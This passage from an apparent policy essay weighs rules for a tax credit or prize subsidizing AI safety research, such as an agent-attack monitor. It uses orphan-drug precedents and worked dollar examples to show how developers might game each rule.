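This is harder to establish for AI research than for a drug. A drug stays the same while researchers study it, and the patients outside the subset already exist, so researchers can in principle test the drug in them. The monitor has no fixed set of outside uses, and its effect depends on the models developers combine it with, including models that nobody has built when the company files its claim.

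An official could run today's agents with and without the monitor, correctly find that it only slows them down, and approve the claim. But the test would not show that the monitor's warnings could improve the training of later agents, because nobody had tried that yet. Similarly, the GPQA science questions became a common test of capability only after their release.

The government could wait five years to pay, by which time more of the monitor's uses would be known. But at 5% interest, $10 million paid in five years is worth about $7.8 million today, and a small company might not be able to wait that long.

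A developer could evade the exclusion by not looking for other uses until it had received the credit, so that it could truthfully say it knew of none. If officials applied the rule strictly, they would also deny the credit to most security research, because customers want secure products. Developers might then delay defenses that the credit would have led them to build early.

When software serves both a company's internal administration and its dealings with outsiders, US tax law presumes that it is for internal use and holds it to a stricter test. But the company can separate out the parts that serve only outsiders and, under certain conditions, count 25% of the spending on the rest.

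A safety credit could similarly presume that dual-use work is ordinary product development. Suppose $6 million of the monitor's $40 million cost paid for tests useful only for safety. The developer could claim all of that and 25% of the remaining $34 million, for a total of $14.5 million in eligible costs. Its credit would fall from $10 million to about $3.6 million. Officials would not have to predict every future use, but the fixed share would be too generous to preference training and too strict for research almost entirely about safety.

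#### Check again when the system is released

Europe checks again at approval whether a drug still qualifies for orphan status. An official could similarly examine an AI product on release, compare the agents with and without the monitor, and inspect training records to see whether the developer had used the monitor to improve the agents.

The developer could pass this check by waiting until after the release to train on the warnings. It could also use them to improve agents available only to its own staff. A single check suits drugs better because a drug's maker cannot change the molecule after approval, while AI developers often update their products. The law would also have to give officials enough time. HMRC, for example, generally has only 12 months from a claim to open a check, unless it later discovers an error it could not have known about.

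The second check would make the credit less certain, which matters most to small companies. It would also need a separate rule for interpretability and other research that may never appear in a product. The general US credit uses a simpler rule that excludes research done after commercial production begins. That rule would suit the monitor poorly, because attackers may reveal its worst weaknesses only after release.

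#### Cap the total for each developer

A cap is the easiest of the five rules to enforce. Officials need to know how much a developer has claimed and which companies it controls, but not what the research was for. The general US credit already treats companies under common control as a single taxpayer.

A cap limits the cost of the subsidy but can also remove its benefit. The larger developer in the earlier example claimed $250 million, of which $236 million was for work it would have done anyway. If Congress allowed each developer to claim at most $80 million of research, this developer would reach the cap with work it had already planned and would earn nothing for doing more. The government would pay $20 million for no new research, whereas without the cap it would pay $62.5 million for $14 million of new research.

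A cap would work better if the subsidy paid only for increases above a base, because work the developer had already planned would use up less of the cap. A developer could still get around the cap by moving projects to a company it influenced but did not legally control. A strict cap could also prevent the largest safety projects, including some that only a company with very advanced models can do.

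#### Reclaim the credit from profitable products

Americans have proposed making companies repay orphan subsidies on very profitable drugs. This would be harder to do for the monitor. A drug has its own price and sales figures, but the monitor would be one part of a larger product. If the agents bring in $2 billion a year, an official would have to decide how much of that is due to the monitor. A 1% share would be $20 million, half of the monitor's $40 million cost, while a 10% share would be $200 million, five times its cost.

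The developer could give the monitor away with the agents and report that it earned nothing. A simpler rule would require repayment whenever a subsidized method appears in a successful product, but some developers might then leave a useful defense out of their products.

Repayment could also delay research. In the earlier example of a $40 million defense, the credit cut the extra cost of building two years early from $6 million to $4.5 million, which made building early worthwhile. If the developer expects the defense to sell well and has to repay the credit either way, the extra cost is again close to $6 million, and the developer waits to build.

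#### Keep the label out of other laws

Orphan status became much more valuable when Congress used it to exempt drugs from Medicare price negotiation. Other laws could likewise attach new benefits to a safety research label. For example, if Congress created a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, a developer might ask for an easier review of its agents because the IRS had accepted their monitor as safety research.

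Congress could prevent this by stating in the credit's statute that a successful claim has no effect under any other law. Officials could apply that rule by reading the laws, without judging the research. Any agency that wanted to exempt safety research would have to write its own definition and check separately that the research met it.

A later Congress could still remove the bar, and developers would have a reason to lobby for that. They could also advertise that the government had recognized their work as safety research. The rule would deter little useful research, because it leaves the credit unchanged. At most, a developer would have to apply separately for any permission it needed to run a risky but valuable safety experiment.

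A related rule should stop developers from claiming two credits for the same spending. Drug companies already have to choose between the orphan credit and the general research credit for the same trial costs. Without a similar rule, the developer could claim both the safety credit and the general credit for the cost of the monitor.

### Paying for results instead of spending

The orphan tax credit subsidizes research spending, while exclusivity rewards only drugs that win approval. A safety subsidy could likewise pay for spending or for results verified by someone outside the company.

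Suppose the government offers a $20 million prize for a monitor that stops 95% of attacks on an AI agent and interrupts no more than 1% of harmless tasks. If the developer has a 50% chance of success, the prize is worth $10 million on average, the same as the credit. But the developer cannot win it by relabelling routine tests, because the prize depends on how well the monitor performs.

The prize can still pay for work that would have happened anyway. If customers already want the monitor, the developer will build it regardless and still collect the $20 million. It might even win by training a more capable model that happens to resist attacks better.

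The government could deal with the second problem by paying only for safety beyond what a model's capability predicts. If *s* is a model's safety score and *k* its capability score, officials could use existing models to estimate the usual relationship, *a* + *bk*, and pay for the difference:

*s* − (*a* + *bk*)

Suppose models with a capability score of 50 usually block 60% of attacks, and models with a score of 70 usually block 70%. The developer of a new model that scores 70 and blocks 82% would earn payment for the extra 12 percentage points. A developer that only trained a larger model and reached the expected 70% would get nothing.

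For this to work, officials would need several reliable measurements:

- **Attacks:** They would have to use new attacks that the developer had not seen, or it could train the monitor to pass the test.
- **False alarms:** A monitor that stopped every action would block every attack but be useless.
- **Capability:** A developer could earn more by making its model look less capable, so officials would have to test the version that customers use.
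- **Other models:** They would need many models to estimate the usual relationship, because correlations based on only a few can be badly wrong, as Wang and colleagues found.

Paying for results also means the developer must finance the work and bear the risk of failure. A large company can do that, but a university or a small firm may need money before it starts.

Resistance to attacks can probably be measured well enough to try paying for results, but interpretability can't, because it lacks good benchmarks. Interpretability made up most of the new research in the hypothetical credit claim, so a subsidy that paid only for results could miss the work most likely to need it. The government would have to subsidize spending on that research instead, using a much narrower definition of eligible research than the eight areas in the current proposal.
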